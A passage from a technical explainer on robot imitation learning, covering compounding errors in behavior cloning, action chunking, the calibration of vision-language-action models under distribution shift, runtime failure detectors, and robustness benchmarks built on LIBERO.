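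The proof uses two systems, A and B, whose demonstrations look identical. The state consists of two numbers, x and y. The relevant demonstrations show how the expert handles deviations in y, but x stays at zero in all of them. A policy that copies the expert's response to y removes the interaction between x and y that had kept system A stable. From then on, each step multiplies any deviation in x by a fixed factor. For one choice of the constants in the proof, the factor is

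1.5 + a in system A, and a − 0.875 in system B

where a is how strongly the policy reacts to x. The deviation shrinks only if the factor lies between −1 and 1. In system A, this requires a value of a between −2.5 and −0.5, and in system B, a value between −0.125 and 1.875. No value satisfies both. Whatever the learner chooses, a deviation grows by at least 19% per step in one of the two systems, and the demonstrations can't reveal which system it is in. The expert for each system would use the right value if x ever drifted, but it never lets x drift. The learner does, because an earlier part of the task includes a movement that it can't copy perfectly.

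Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not copy the expert. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated this construction, the cloned policy performed worse in use as training continued, even though its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random movements did better than all the learned policies because they didn't feed the robot's own errors back into its actions.

A policy can avoid the result by violating one of its assumptions. One way is to use action chunks. The robot doesn't react to its own errors during a chunk, so the stable system has time to damp them. Another way is to use a *diffusion policy*, a network that produces an action by gradually refining random noise. The amount and kind of randomness can differ from state to state. In a simplified example, the policy has learned the size of the correction but not its direction, so it picks a direction at random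 at every step. Each step has a 50% chance of eliminating the deviation for good. After ten steps, the deviation survives in only about one run in a thousand, but in that run it has become very large.

Plain behavior cloning also avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrations are spread out enough in every direction to show how the expert corrects each kind of deviation. This matters most for systems that are unstable on their own, such as a robot balancing on two wheels. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in some of these systems, the error of any policy that learns only from the expert's ordinary runs can double at every step, however complex the policy. At that rate, an error of one part in a thousand would reach full size in about ten steps.

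### When longer tasks cost nothing extra

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They proved that for a deterministic expert, the gap between the expert's total reward and the cloned policy's is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

8R log(2N/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward, N is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task doesn't appear. If every step can earn up to one point, then R equals T, and the gap grows in proportion to T instead of its square.

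Part of the explanation is that longer demonstrations contain more information. Foster and colleagues train the policy with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalises it for giving the expert's action a low probability and adds up these penalties over the whole demonstration. If each demonstration is twice as long, the learner has twice as many examples, and its error rate per step, ε, can fall by half. Ross and Bagnell treated ε as fixed, but if it falls in this way, T²ε grows only in proportion to T.

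The other part concerns the policy's own mistakes. The policy and the expert face the same situations with the same probabilities until they first disagree, so a run is equally likely to contain a disagreement whichever of them is in control. If the policy would depart from the expert somewhere in 5% of the expert's runs, it also does so in 5% of its own, and it loses at most 5% of R on average, whatever happens after the first disagreement.

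The result requires the set of policies the learner chooses from to include the expert's. Otherwise, the remaining mismatch can again be multiplied by the length of the task. The policy must also use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all learned robot policies do. A learner that needs a separate rule for each of the T steps must learn T rules from the same demonstrations, and its error again grows with the square of T. Foster and colleagues use this distinction to reconcile their result with earlier proofs, including the one in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, that no algorithm can avoid such growth in the worst case. The error can also grow this way if the expert randomises its actions.

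Simchowitz and colleagues explain that this guarantee doesn't extend to steering because it requires the policy to choose exactly the same action as the expert nearly all the time. That is feasible with two corridors but not with a continuous range of angles. Suppose a learner estimates a smooth curve from n exact points. Its estimate at a new point can be within about 1/n of the curve, but in the worst case it will never be exact. The policy's action would then differ from the expert's at the first step of every run, and a bound based on how often they differ couldn't rule out total failure. Engineers could round the angles to a fixed set of values, but rounding leaves small errors that can also grow exponentially.

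So the two results agree, and they apply to different parts of the same robot's work. Foster and colleagues' guarantee may hold when the delivery robot picks a corridor, while exponential error growth becomes possible when it steers along the corridor. Foster and colleagues also trained policies for a simulated walking figure with continuous joint commands, and found no greater loss on longer walks. The lower bound describes a worst case. It shows that ordinary demonstrations can't rule out exponential growth, but not how often that growth occurs in robots.

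### Collecting corrections

If the trouble is that the policy reaches states the expert never visited, one answer is to ask the expert about those states. Ross and colleagues' method, *DAgger* (short for dataset aggregation), does this in rounds:

1. The engineers train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. The policy controls the robot, and the engineers record the states it reaches.
3. The expert supplies the action it would have taken in each of those states.
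4. The engineers add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy, and repeat from the second step.

The training data come to include the situations that the policy's own mistakes produce, so a low training error is now some evidence of good performance in use. Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most about uTε. In the kart race, the policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after 15.

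This method takes up the expert's time. Each training round in the kart race added about 1,000 images that needed a steering command. In Super Mario Bros., each round added 5,000, but there the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, which could label any number of them. With a real robot, a person has to supply the labels, and the unfinished policy makes its mistakes on actual hardware.

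A common variant, HG-DAgger, reduces the work by collecting corrections only where a person judges that the policy needs help. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, used a partly automated version on a simulated arm that screws a leg into a table. For each failure, they marked by hand the moment to intervene, reset the simulation to that moment and collected a correction. They added 40 corrections per round for three rounds. The corrections mainly fixed basic failures such as missed insertions. When the demonstrations contained human-like pauses and repeated alignments, the policy still sometimes kept aligning the leg without picking it up. The corrections contained the same hesitations, and a policy that received only the two latest images could not determine how long it had already hesitated.

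It may be possible to get this benefit without repeated rounds of data collection. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, propose adding random disturbances to the expert's movements during some demonstrations, so that the recordings show how the expert corrects for them. They prove that this prevents errors from growing exponentially, even in systems that are unstable on their own, if the expert can stabilise them. On a simulated running robot, it did about as well as more elaborate methods that collect data in rounds. On a simulated humanoid, those methods sometimes did worse, partly because their unfinished policies moved so badly that the states they reached were of little use.

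All these methods address the shift that the robot's own errors cause, but they don't prepare it for glass walls if the expert's corrections all come from buildings without glass.

### Action chunks and their price

Action chunking changes the policy's output rather than its training data, by having it predict several actions at once. With ten actions per chunk, a policy makes 50 decisions in a 500-step task instead of 500. If one decision in a thousand were wrong and the policy never recovered, it would lose about 13 steps on average with chunks and 107 without them. But predicting ten actions from one image is harder than predicting one. If the error rate rose to one chunk in a hundred, the policy would lose about 109 steps, slightly more than without chunks.

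In practice, chunks help a great deal. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, trained diffusion policies on the LIBERO tasks. Using chunks instead of single actions raised the success rate from 69% to 89% on a set of 90 tasks, and from 20% to 89% on another set of ten.

Lazzati and colleagues also tested delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an image from several steps earlier. These policies succeeded 94% of the time on the 90 tasks while making as many decisions as a single-action policy, so making fewer decisions is not the main reason chunks help. The proposed explanation is that the robot had drifted less when the earlier image was taken, so that image is closer to the training data. They also prove that delay and chunks reduce the worst-case growth of errors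 equally. Over 20 steps, ignoring constant factors, an error can grow by a factor of about a million with single actions and about 1,300 with chunks or delays of five steps. For arms that move directly to a commanded position, errors grow much more slowly over H steps, in proportion to H² for single actions and H²/k for chunks of k actions.

Delay alone doesn't explain all of chunking's advantage. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, chunked policies succeeded 75% of the time and delayed policies 52%. Choosing the delay at random at each step raised the delayed policy's success rate to 72%. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunked policy also benefits from combining several predictions made from images of different ages, much as a group of separately trained models benefits from combining predictions.

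Researchers disagree about how much of the gain from chunking actions comes from reducing compounding errors. Zhang and colleagues prove that chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable when the robot acts without new observations. They argue that this often holds for robot arms, because a fast low-level controller pulls the arm toward each commanded position. Zeng and colleagues found that longer chunks clearly helped by reducing compounding only when they had as few as 100 demonstrations. With 200 or more, chunks mainly helped policies with short memories imitate pauses and other human habits that depend on earlier events.

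Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested the stability assumption by adding small errors to a robot's actions in twelve manipulation tasks. The error clearly shrank in few states, whether the robot finished the chunk or looked again and chose new actions. Where the measurements were clear enough to tell, errors often grew, and looking again rarely made them shrink instead. Goyal therefore recommends training policies on deviations and how to recover from them, instead of expecting ordinary imitation to teach recovery.

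Even where chunks reduce compounding, they make the robot slower to react to changes around it. Zeng and colleagues report that some leading policies act for half a second to a second before they process a new image. A delivery robot moving at 1 m per second with one-second chunks could travel a metre before it begins to respond to a person stepping into its path. With chunks of an eighth of a second, like those of GR00T N1, it could travel about 13 cm, but it would make eight times as many decisions, each based on a state that its earlier errors may have shifted. For policies with short memories, tests of different chunk lengths usually favour one between the extremes.

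## Can an agent tell that its training no longer applies?

In the office block with glass walls, the delivery robot drives 26 m per junction because it can't detect that its predictor has become less accurate. If it could recognise glass, it would average 14.8 m. A policy that has drifted away from its demonstrations could also limit the damage if it detected the drift in time. The confidence that the network already reports is the first place to look for a warning.

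### Why a network can be sure of a wrong answer

A classifier computes a score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With two corridors, only the difference d between their scores matters, and the favoured corridor gets the probability

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Suppose the predictor has learned that bright corridors are usually open, and the brightest corridor in training gave d = 2, or 88% confidence that it was open. If the score keeps growing in proportion to brightness, a reflection five times as bright gives d = 10, or 99.995%. The slope of the score was learned from familiar images but also applies to unfamiliar ones. The confidence depends on how far the image is from the boundary between the two answers, not on how far it is from the training data.

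In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers under distribution shift by distorting test images in 16 ways, each at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew. A standard correction called *temperature scaling*, which adjusts all the confidences with one number chosen on held-out data, worked well on undistorted images but much less well on strongly distorted ones. In a simpler test with networks that read handwritten digits, most methods were highly confident about pictures that were not digits. These networks were small by current standards, but the correction's weakness has little to do with size, because engineers choose the number for one mix of images and the robot then encounters a different one.

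In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that networks' outputs tended to move toward a constant as inputs became less familiar, across eight datasets of images and text. That constant was often close to the best guess possible without seeing the input, which for a classifier is how often each label occurred in training. Many researchers had instead concluded that networks are generally overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues' explanation is that the later layers of a trained network respond strongly only to the patterns that training inputs produce. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on constants that the network adds regardless of the input. There were exceptions, such as images altered to mislead the network.

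The two findings are compatible. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% while confidence falls from 90% to 80%, the network has become less confident and also worse calibrated. Kang and colleagues also describe a tendency across whole datasets, so a particular reflection can still cause a very confident mistake.

What a robot's network predicts determines whether the fallback protects it. In one of Kang and colleagues' tests, naming the right one of ten classes earned 1 point, naming a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, but a network that predicted the reward for each option abstained more often as the images got noisier. This was because its predictions fell back toward the average rewards in training, which were −3.5 for naming any given class and 0 for abstaining.

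Whether the corridor robot looks before entering could depend on what its network predicts. A network that predicts which corridor is correct would fall back to about 50% if left and right were equally common in training, and the robot would look. If a second network predicts whether the first one is correct, and its average answer in training was 90%, it would fall back to 90% and the robot would enter without looking.

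### Measuring what the network doesn't know

A confidence of 50% may mean that the scene is truly a toss-up or that the network has never encountered anything like it. An *ensemble* can help to separate the two. Engineers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree where the data leave little room for disagreement, and may differ elsewhere. A common measure of their epistemic uncertainty is

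entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

If two networks both give the left corridor 50%, this is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, because they agree. If one gives it 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own entropy is only 0.08 bits. The difference of 0.92 bits comes from their disagreement, which more training data could settle.

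In Ovadia and colleagues' tests, ensembles of ten networks stayed the best calibrated under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the gain. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals, so the ensembles' total size does not explain the result. But networks that learned from the same buildings can share a mistake. If all of them have learned that bright corridors are open, they will agree about the reflection. Running several copies of a VLA with billions of parameters also takes a lot of computation.

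Another approach measures how far a new input is from the training data, usually by comparing the network's internal activity rather than raw pixels. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a *coin-flip network*. It assigns a random list of +1s and −1s to every moment of the training demonstrations, and trains a small network to predict the list from the VLA's internal activity. Because the lists are random, the best output for a pattern that occurred n times is the average of its n lists. The more lists are averaged, the more the +1s and −1s cancel, so the average square of the entries is 1/n, which is 1 for a pattern that occurred once and 0.01 for one that occurred 100 times. A large output therefore means that the situation was rare in training.

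However, unfamiliar situations don't always lead to failure. Agia tested several distance measures on a simulated task in which two robots close a box. The policy still succeeded in 41% of runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes, but the distance measures raised a false alarm in every successful run.

If a robot's policy has random outputs, as diffusion policies do, the robot can also sample several actions and see how much they vary. But variation can be harmless. If some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the samples will form two clusters, and either route is fine. Sampling more actions also takes longer. In the tests reported in *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection for VLAs, generating ten actions instead of one took the model π0 about 1.5 times as long and a variant, π0-FAST, 2.2 times as long. And because all the samples come from one network, they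 can all reflect the same false assumption.

### How well calibrated are VLAs?

Researchers usually report calibration with two numbers. They compute the *expected calibration error* (ECE) by sorting a robot's attempts into groups by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averaging the gaps. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). Lower is better for both. The table shows three versions of the corridor robot in the glass building, each looking whenever its confidence is below 85%.

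| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | Distance per junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% at every junction | 0.30 | 0.33 | 26 m |
| 60% at every junction | 0 | 0.24 | 16 m |
| 45% between glass walls, 95% elsewhere | 0 | 0.19 | 14.8 m |

The last two robots are perfectly calibrated, but only the third can tell a good junction from a bad one. The Brier score reflects this difference and the ECE doesn't, so a low ECE alone is weak evidence that a robot's confidence is useful.

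*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) is an early study of calibration in VLAs. It tested four models that build each movement from discrete tokens. OpenVLA, for example, picks one token for each of seven components of a movement and assigns a probability to each choice. The study treated the average of these probabilities as the model's confidence that it would complete the task.

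Confidence in the next movement is only a stand-in for confidence in the outcome. In the simulated tests, calibration improved until about halfway through a task, as the camera showed more of what was happening, and often worsened toward the end. If the robot has already knocked over the bottle it was supposed to place on a rack, its chance of success may be zero, but the policy can still be sure of what to do next.

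Zollo and Zemel also tried two ways to improve the confidence estimates. The first averages the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, while the robot still acts on the original wording. This reduced the ECE by up to about 40%. The second corrects each component of the movement separately, because some components were up to twice as badly calibrated as others. In some cases, this reduced the ECE by almost 20% compared with a single correction for all components. They worked entirely in simulation and mostly under familiar conditions, so their results provide little evidence about calibration under shift.

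Many current VLAs, including π0.5, generate continuous movements and have no token probabilities to average. VLAConf avoids the problem by using the model's internal activity, in four steps:

1. The engineers train the coin-flip network on successful demonstrations. It also receives the number of steps since the start, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp and a bad sign after one.
2. During a run, the network gives each moment a score for unfamiliarity.
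3. The method combines the scores so far, by taking either their average or their maximum.
4. A formula with two adjustable numbers turns the result into a probability of success. The engineers choose these numbers using a small set of runs whose outcomes they know.

On the standard LIBERO tasks, VLAConf's confidence estimates for π0.5 had an ECE of 0.062 and a Brier score of 0.068. A method that gave every run the average success rate had a better ECE, 0.017, but a worse Brier score, 0.094. That method could not rank runs because it gave them all the same confidence, whereas VLAConf gave a random successful run a higher confidence than a random failed one 88% of the time.

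Huang and colleagues then used two sets of LIBERO tasks with changes such as new layouts, lighting and camera positions. For each set, they chose the two numbers in step 4 again, using runs from that set with known outcomes. The ECE for π0.5 averaged 0.020 on one set and 0.043 on the other. These low values don't show that calibration would hold under shift without such runs, which the corridor robot would not have before it started work in the glass building.

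Some overconfidence remained even with this help. Under changes to the meaning of the task, π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of runs and the Brier score was 0.034. Predicting a 100% chance of success for every run would give the same score, so the confidence estimates probably stayed high in most of the failed runs. On a real robot that folded a towel in 24 of 48 attempts, the Brier score was 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. VLAConf did better on the two easier real-robot tasks.

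In a further test, when the confidence was low, an expert policy took over from π0.5 for up to four action chunks and then handed control back. Across 300 simulated runs, the success rate rose from 88.7% without help to 94.7% with help in 10% of runs. Helping in a similar share of runs picked at random gave 89.7%, so low confidence was a useful sign of which runs needed help. With help in 30% of runs, the success rate was only 92.0%, perhaps because some handovers disturbed runs that were going well.

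The handover test was retrospective. To select the 10% of runs that got help, Huang and colleagues ranked recordings of complete runs without help by their highest risk score. A working robot would have to decide before it knew how the rest of the run would go, or how its risk compared with that of later runs. The test also used standard tasks, without any shift. So neither the handover test nor the tests with altered scenes show that a VLA's confidence stays calibrated under an unforeseen shift without new labelled data.

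### Detecting a failure while it happens

A robot may not need an exact probability of success if it can at least raise an alarm when a run is going wrong. Two rates describe how well it does this: the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm, and the share of successful runs that trigger a false one.

*Sentinel* (Agia et al., 2024) combines two detectors and needs no examples of failure. The faster one checks whether the policy's successive predictions are consistent. A policy that predicts chunks of actions usually carries out only the first part of each chunk before predicting the next, so successive chunks overlap. Sentinel samples many chunks at each prediction, measures how much the new predictions for the overlapping period differ from the old ones, and adds the difference to a running total. If the robot keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, the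 total grows quickly. Sentinel raises an alarm when the total exceeds the level that 95% of successful runs stayed below.

A robot can also fail while sticking to a plan, for example by consistently putting an object in the wrong place. Sentinel's second detector therefore uses GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that can interpret images, to assess from a video of the run so far whether the robot is making progress. A reply took 14 seconds on average, which was acceptable because such failures develop slowly.

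In the box-closing task, the faster detector alone caught 99% of failures, with false alarms in 6% of successful runs. In tests where most failures were of the consistent kind, it caught only 44%. Adding the video check raised this to 93% and increased the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. With a real robot that pushed a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. Ten failures is a small sample, though, and a detector that catches only three in four would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

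In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) present FIPER, a method that raises an alarm only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its sampled actions are also scattered. To measure familiarity, they give one small network fixed random weights and train a second one to reproduce its outputs on images from successful runs. The two networks' outputs match on similar images but differ on unfamiliar ones, where the second network has not learned what the first will produce. To measure scatter, they sort the sampled movements into bins and compute the entropy. It is low if the samples form a few tight clusters, so a choice between left and right doesn't count as scatter. FIPER adds up each score over the last few steps, so a single odd image seldom triggers an alarm.

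Across five simulated and real tasks, FIPER caught 92% of failures and raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. A stricter threshold lowered these rates to 72% and 16%. When either of the two signals was enough to raise an alarm, the stricter threshold caught 98% of failures but also flagged 82% of successful runs.

Requiring both signals makes sense if a policy that is sure of its action can usually handle an unfamiliar scene. But between glass walls, the scene is unfamiliar and the corridor robot still confidently picks the wrong corridor, so a detector that needs both signals may raise no alarm. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a detector for VLAs that instead raises an alarm if either of its two scores is too high.

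*SAFE* learns from failures as well as successes. Engineers run a VLA on many tasks and label each run as a success or a failure, without marking when the failed runs went wrong. They train a network of one or two layers to turn the VLA's internal activity at each step into a failure score. The network adds less than a millisecond per step. The idea is that failures on different tasks produce similar internal activity, so the detector may also work on tasks it was not trained on.

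The results partly support this. In simulation, one version of SAFE gave a random failed run a higher score than a random successful one 81% of the time on training tasks and 78% on new ones. The best distance measure fell from 81% to 74%. Methods based on the VLA's own token probabilities achieved only 48% to 62%, little better than the 50% expected by chance. Zollo and Zemel's more favourable results are consistent with this, because a model's average confidence can match its success rate without indicating which runs will fail.

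Comparisons between detectors depend heavily on how researchers set them up. In Agia's experiments, Sentinel's faster detector had a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged) above 90% on the PushT task. Römer and colleagues found 71% on the same recorded runs, using one window length and threshold type for all five tasks and averaging over ten threshold levels.

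### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Turning a failure score into an alarm requires a threshold. Sentinel, FIPER and SAFE all use a version of *conformal prediction*, which sets the threshold from a sample of successful runs and guarantees a limit on false alarms without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed.

In a simple version, the engineers record 19 successful runs, note the highest failure score in each, and use the highest of the 19 as the threshold. If the next successful run is of the same kind, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it ranks first and triggers a false alarm is therefore 1 in 20, or 5%. With only ten successful runs, as in Agia's chair test, the lowest false-alarm rate this method can guarantee is 1 in 11, about 9%. SAFE and FIPER can also use a threshold that changes over time,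 because scores often rise during a normal run.

The argument requires the old and new runs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which uses the same method to monitor VLAs, states this condition explicitly. Distribution shift breaks this condition. If the engineers recorded all 19 runs between ordinary walls, and glass raises the failure score even when the robot finds its way, nearly every successful run in the new building could trigger a false alarm.

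FIPER shows such a gap. Its stricter type of threshold should have limited false alarms to 5.5% on average, across settings from 1% to 10%, but the actual rate was 16%. One likely reason is that many of the successful test runs took place under altered conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Another is that Römer and colleagues used one set of runs both to train one of the scores and to set the thresholds, which the proof doesn't strictly allow. The more sensitive type of threshold, which caught 92% of failures, has no such guarantee even under familiar conditions.

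The guarantee also doesn't cover missed failures. A detector that never raises an alarm would satisfy any limit on false alarms. Agia points out that guaranteeing detection would require recordings of failures as well as successes, and the recorded failures would have to resemble those that occur in use.

Researchers still often set thresholds this way. *FailureSpot* (2026) takes its calibration runs from tasks the detector has already seen, while *SAFECAST* (2026) extends SAFE to cases where the conditions in use differ from those in the original data. The detector itself may also become less accurate in unfamiliar conditions. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (November 2026) includes a test in which a detector classified a real robot's failures by type. Its accuracy was 54% to 57% in familiar cases and 13% to 22% in unfamiliar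 ones, where random guessing would give 20%.

Tests before deployment have a similar limit. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) certifies a policy by running it many times with artificial noise in its sensors and motors and computing an upper bound on its failure rate. By its formula, 59 runs without a failure are enough to state with 95% confidence that the policy fails less than 5% of the time. The certificate applies only to the types and amounts of sensor and motor noise tested, so it doesn't cover failures caused by a glass wall.

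### What a detector is worth at a junction

*RESCUE* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate a detector together with the action its alarm triggers, rather than by how well it predicts failure. When the corridor robot gets an alarm, it looks first and travels 16 m in total. Otherwise, it goes straight in.

Suppose the detector recognises 80% of glass junctions and raises a false alarm at 10% of ordinary ones. Between glass walls, the robot averages 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 32 = 19.2 m. Between ordinary walls, it averages 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.4 m. In the new building, where 70% of the junctions have glass, the overall average is

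0.7 × 19.2 + 0.3 × 12.4 = 17.2 m

This is much better than the 26 m it would drive without a detector, but worse than the 16 m it would drive if it looked at every junction. The table adds two detectors with the same rates as FIPER's two thresholds. These are only illustrations, because FIPER detects failed runs rather than glass.

| What the robot does | Training buildings (10% glass) | New building (70% glass) |
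|---|---|---|
| Never looks | 14 m | 26 m |
| Always looks | 16 m | 16 m |
| Detector: 72% caught, 16% false alarms | 13.4 m | 18.1 m |
| Detector: 80% caught, 10% false alarms | 13.1 m | 17.2 m |
| Detector: 92% caught, 35% false alarms | 13.8 m | 16.1 m |
| Perfect detector | 12.4 m | 14.8 m |

The most sensitive of the three imperfect detectors performs best in the new building but worst in the training buildings, because most junctions there are ordinary and its false alarms waste distance. An engineer who chose a detector by its results in the training buildings would therefore reject the one that works best under the shift it was meant to catch.

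A detector with a 10% false-alarm rate has to catch just over 90% of the glass junctions in the new building to beat always looking. With a weaker detector, too many of the junctions that raise no alarm still have glass. When the detector that catches 80% of them raises no alarm, there is still a 34% chance that the junction has glass, and the predictor is right only 78% of the time. Going straight in becomes worthwhile at 85%, so a robot that accounted for this would look even without an alarm, and would drive 16 m.

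The robot can also learn from how often the alarm goes off. The 80% detector raises an alarm at 17% of junctions in the training buildings and at 59% in the new building. Over 20 junctions that is about 12 alarms instead of three or four, which is strong evidence that the building is different. The robot could then start looking at every junction, although the detector is too weak to rely on at any single one. It could work out the actual share of glass from the alarms only if the detector's two rates were the same in the new building as in the training buildings. If the new building has a kind of glass that the detector seldom recognises, there may be no more alarms than usual.

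## How much do current robot policies lose when conditions change?

The delivery robot's predictor loses 30 percentage points of accuracy in our example of the building with glass walls, and researchers who test current robot policies under changed conditions find losses of about the same size. Most of these tests use simulated robot arms, because a simulator can repeat a scene while changing only one thing. Most also build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks on which many VLAs now do very well.

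### High scores on familiar tasks

LIBERO has four groups of ten tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate or two coffee pots on a stove, and the standard test runs each task 50 times. In 2025, OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, succeeded in 97.1% of runs. The best score that *ΔWAM* (2026) cites is 98.6%. LIBERO scores are now so close to 100% that they hardly distinguish the leading policies.

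One reason for the high scores is that the test tasks are so similar to the training tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that each test task has the same instruction, objects, background and goal as a training task, and differs only by small changes in where the objects start. When they moved the object more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero. The success rate of π0.5 reached zero at about 0.4 units. They also describe a policy that could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks, but failed when told to do both in one instruction.

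*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of static shift, one kind at a time. Moving the external camera and changing the arm's starting pose lowered success rates the most. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a moved camera and to 6.6% with an unusual starting pose. OpenVLA-OFT's fell to 59.7% with the moved camera and 37.2% with the unusual pose, but it still succeeded 92.4% of the time against a new background.

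A second camera on the robot's wrist helped a lot. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without one succeeded in only 16.8% of runs when the external camera moved. The wrist camera travels with the arm, so its view stays much the same wherever the external camera is. When Fei and colleagues replaced the external camera's images with black frames, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs.

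π0 succeeded 70.4% of the time under the layout changes in *LIBERO-Plus*, but it never succeeded on one group of tasks when Zhou and colleagues changed the objects' positions. The layout category in *LIBERO-Plus* includes scenes where the only change is some extra objects on the table, which π0 handled mostly well. A figure for "robustness to layout" therefore depends heavily on which changes the testers include.

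Policies have improved since then, though unevenly. OpenVLA-OFT's seven scores in *LIBERO-Plus* average about 73%, the best of the original ten policies. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% over all 10,030 variants for a policy that scored 96.75% on LIBERO itself and had no additional training for the variants. *ΔWAM* reports 87.8% for a newer policy, which scored 96.2% with unusual starting poses but only 60.9% with a moved camera, where its best competitor reached about 76%. The gap was even wider for a policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which scored over 88% with noisy images and with reworded instructions, but 9.8% with a moved camera.

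### The same run with and without a change

All of those changes are in place before the arm starts to move. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied changes that happen during a task. They ran each of 8,000 cases twice, with the same starting scene, instruction and random seed. The robot carried out exactly the same actions in both runs until its gripper came near a chosen object. Then one thing changed in one run and stayed changed, while the other run continued undisturbed. Any difference in outcome therefore comes from the change and what followed it, rather than from luck earlier in the run.

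The cases come from *LIBERO-Plus* and *LIBERO-PRO*, so the scenes already contained a static shift. This is why even the best policy succeeded in only 80.3% of runs without the new change. The change lowered the success rates of all fourteen policies, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. The table shows six of the policies, with drops computed from unrounded rates.

| Policy | Success without the change | Success with the change | Drop in points | Share of successful runs that then failed |
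|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 80.3% | 66.9% | 13.4 | 20.8% |
| π0.5 | 79.7% | 65.7% | 13.9 | 21.6% |
| HiMem-WAM | 73.0% | 57.7% | 15.3 | 26.6% |
| DiT4DiT | 65.1% | 39.4% | 25.7 | 42.3% |
| X-VLA | 62.6% | 37.7% | 24.9 | 43.3% |
| SmolVLA | 26.1% | 15.0% | 11.0 | 56.1% |

SmolVLA, a small model with 0.45 billion parameters, had the smallest drop in success rate of the fourteen, but it lost the largest share of its original successes. Without the change, it succeeded in 2,086 of 8,000 runs. With the change, 1,170 of those runs failed, and 287 runs that had failed before succeeded. The net loss of 883 runs is 11.0% of all 8,000, but the 1,170 failures are 56.1% of its original successes. A policy that seldom succeeds has few successes to lose, so its success rate can't fall far. MolmoAct2 lost more runs, 1,336, but it started with 6,427 successes.

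The share of lost successes can overstate the harm, because some runs are so close to failure that almost any disturbance may tip them either way. When the camera shifted in the middle of a task, HiMem-WAM failed in 66 runs that it would otherwise have completed, and completed 67 that it would otherwise have failed. By the measure in the table's last column, it lost 9% of its successes, although the shift did it no harm on average. Subtracting the gained runs from the lost ones still leaves a net loss of 17% of MolmoAct2's successes and 42% of SmolVLA's, even though SmolVLA's success rate fell by only 11 points.

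### Which changes do the most damage

The eight kinds of change in *LIBERO-MAX* have very different effects. For each kind, the table gives the median, smallest and largest loss among the fourteen policies, in percentage points.

| Change during the task | Median loss | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The object to pick up moves | 41 | 24 to 53 |
| The camera shifts | 29 | gain of 1 to loss of 56 |
| The images become noisy and partly blocked | 27 | 17 to 68 |
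| The place to put the object moves | 25 | 14 to 52 |
| Five irrelevant objects appear | 13 | 4 to 26 |
| An obstacle appears | 4 | 2 to 8 |
| The colours of the image change | 3 | 0 to 24 |
| The lighting changes | 1 | gain of 1 to loss of 8 |

Moving the target object was the most harmful change for eleven of the policies. Camera shifts hurt X-VLA most, and image noise hurt DiT4DiT and Fast-WAM most, cutting Fast-WAM's success rate from 43.4% to 0.3%. These results fit the argument that the size of a shift poorly predicts its harm. Moving a can changes only a few pixels but makes the robot's current reach wrong. The correct movement stays the same under new lighting, even though nearly every pixel changes.

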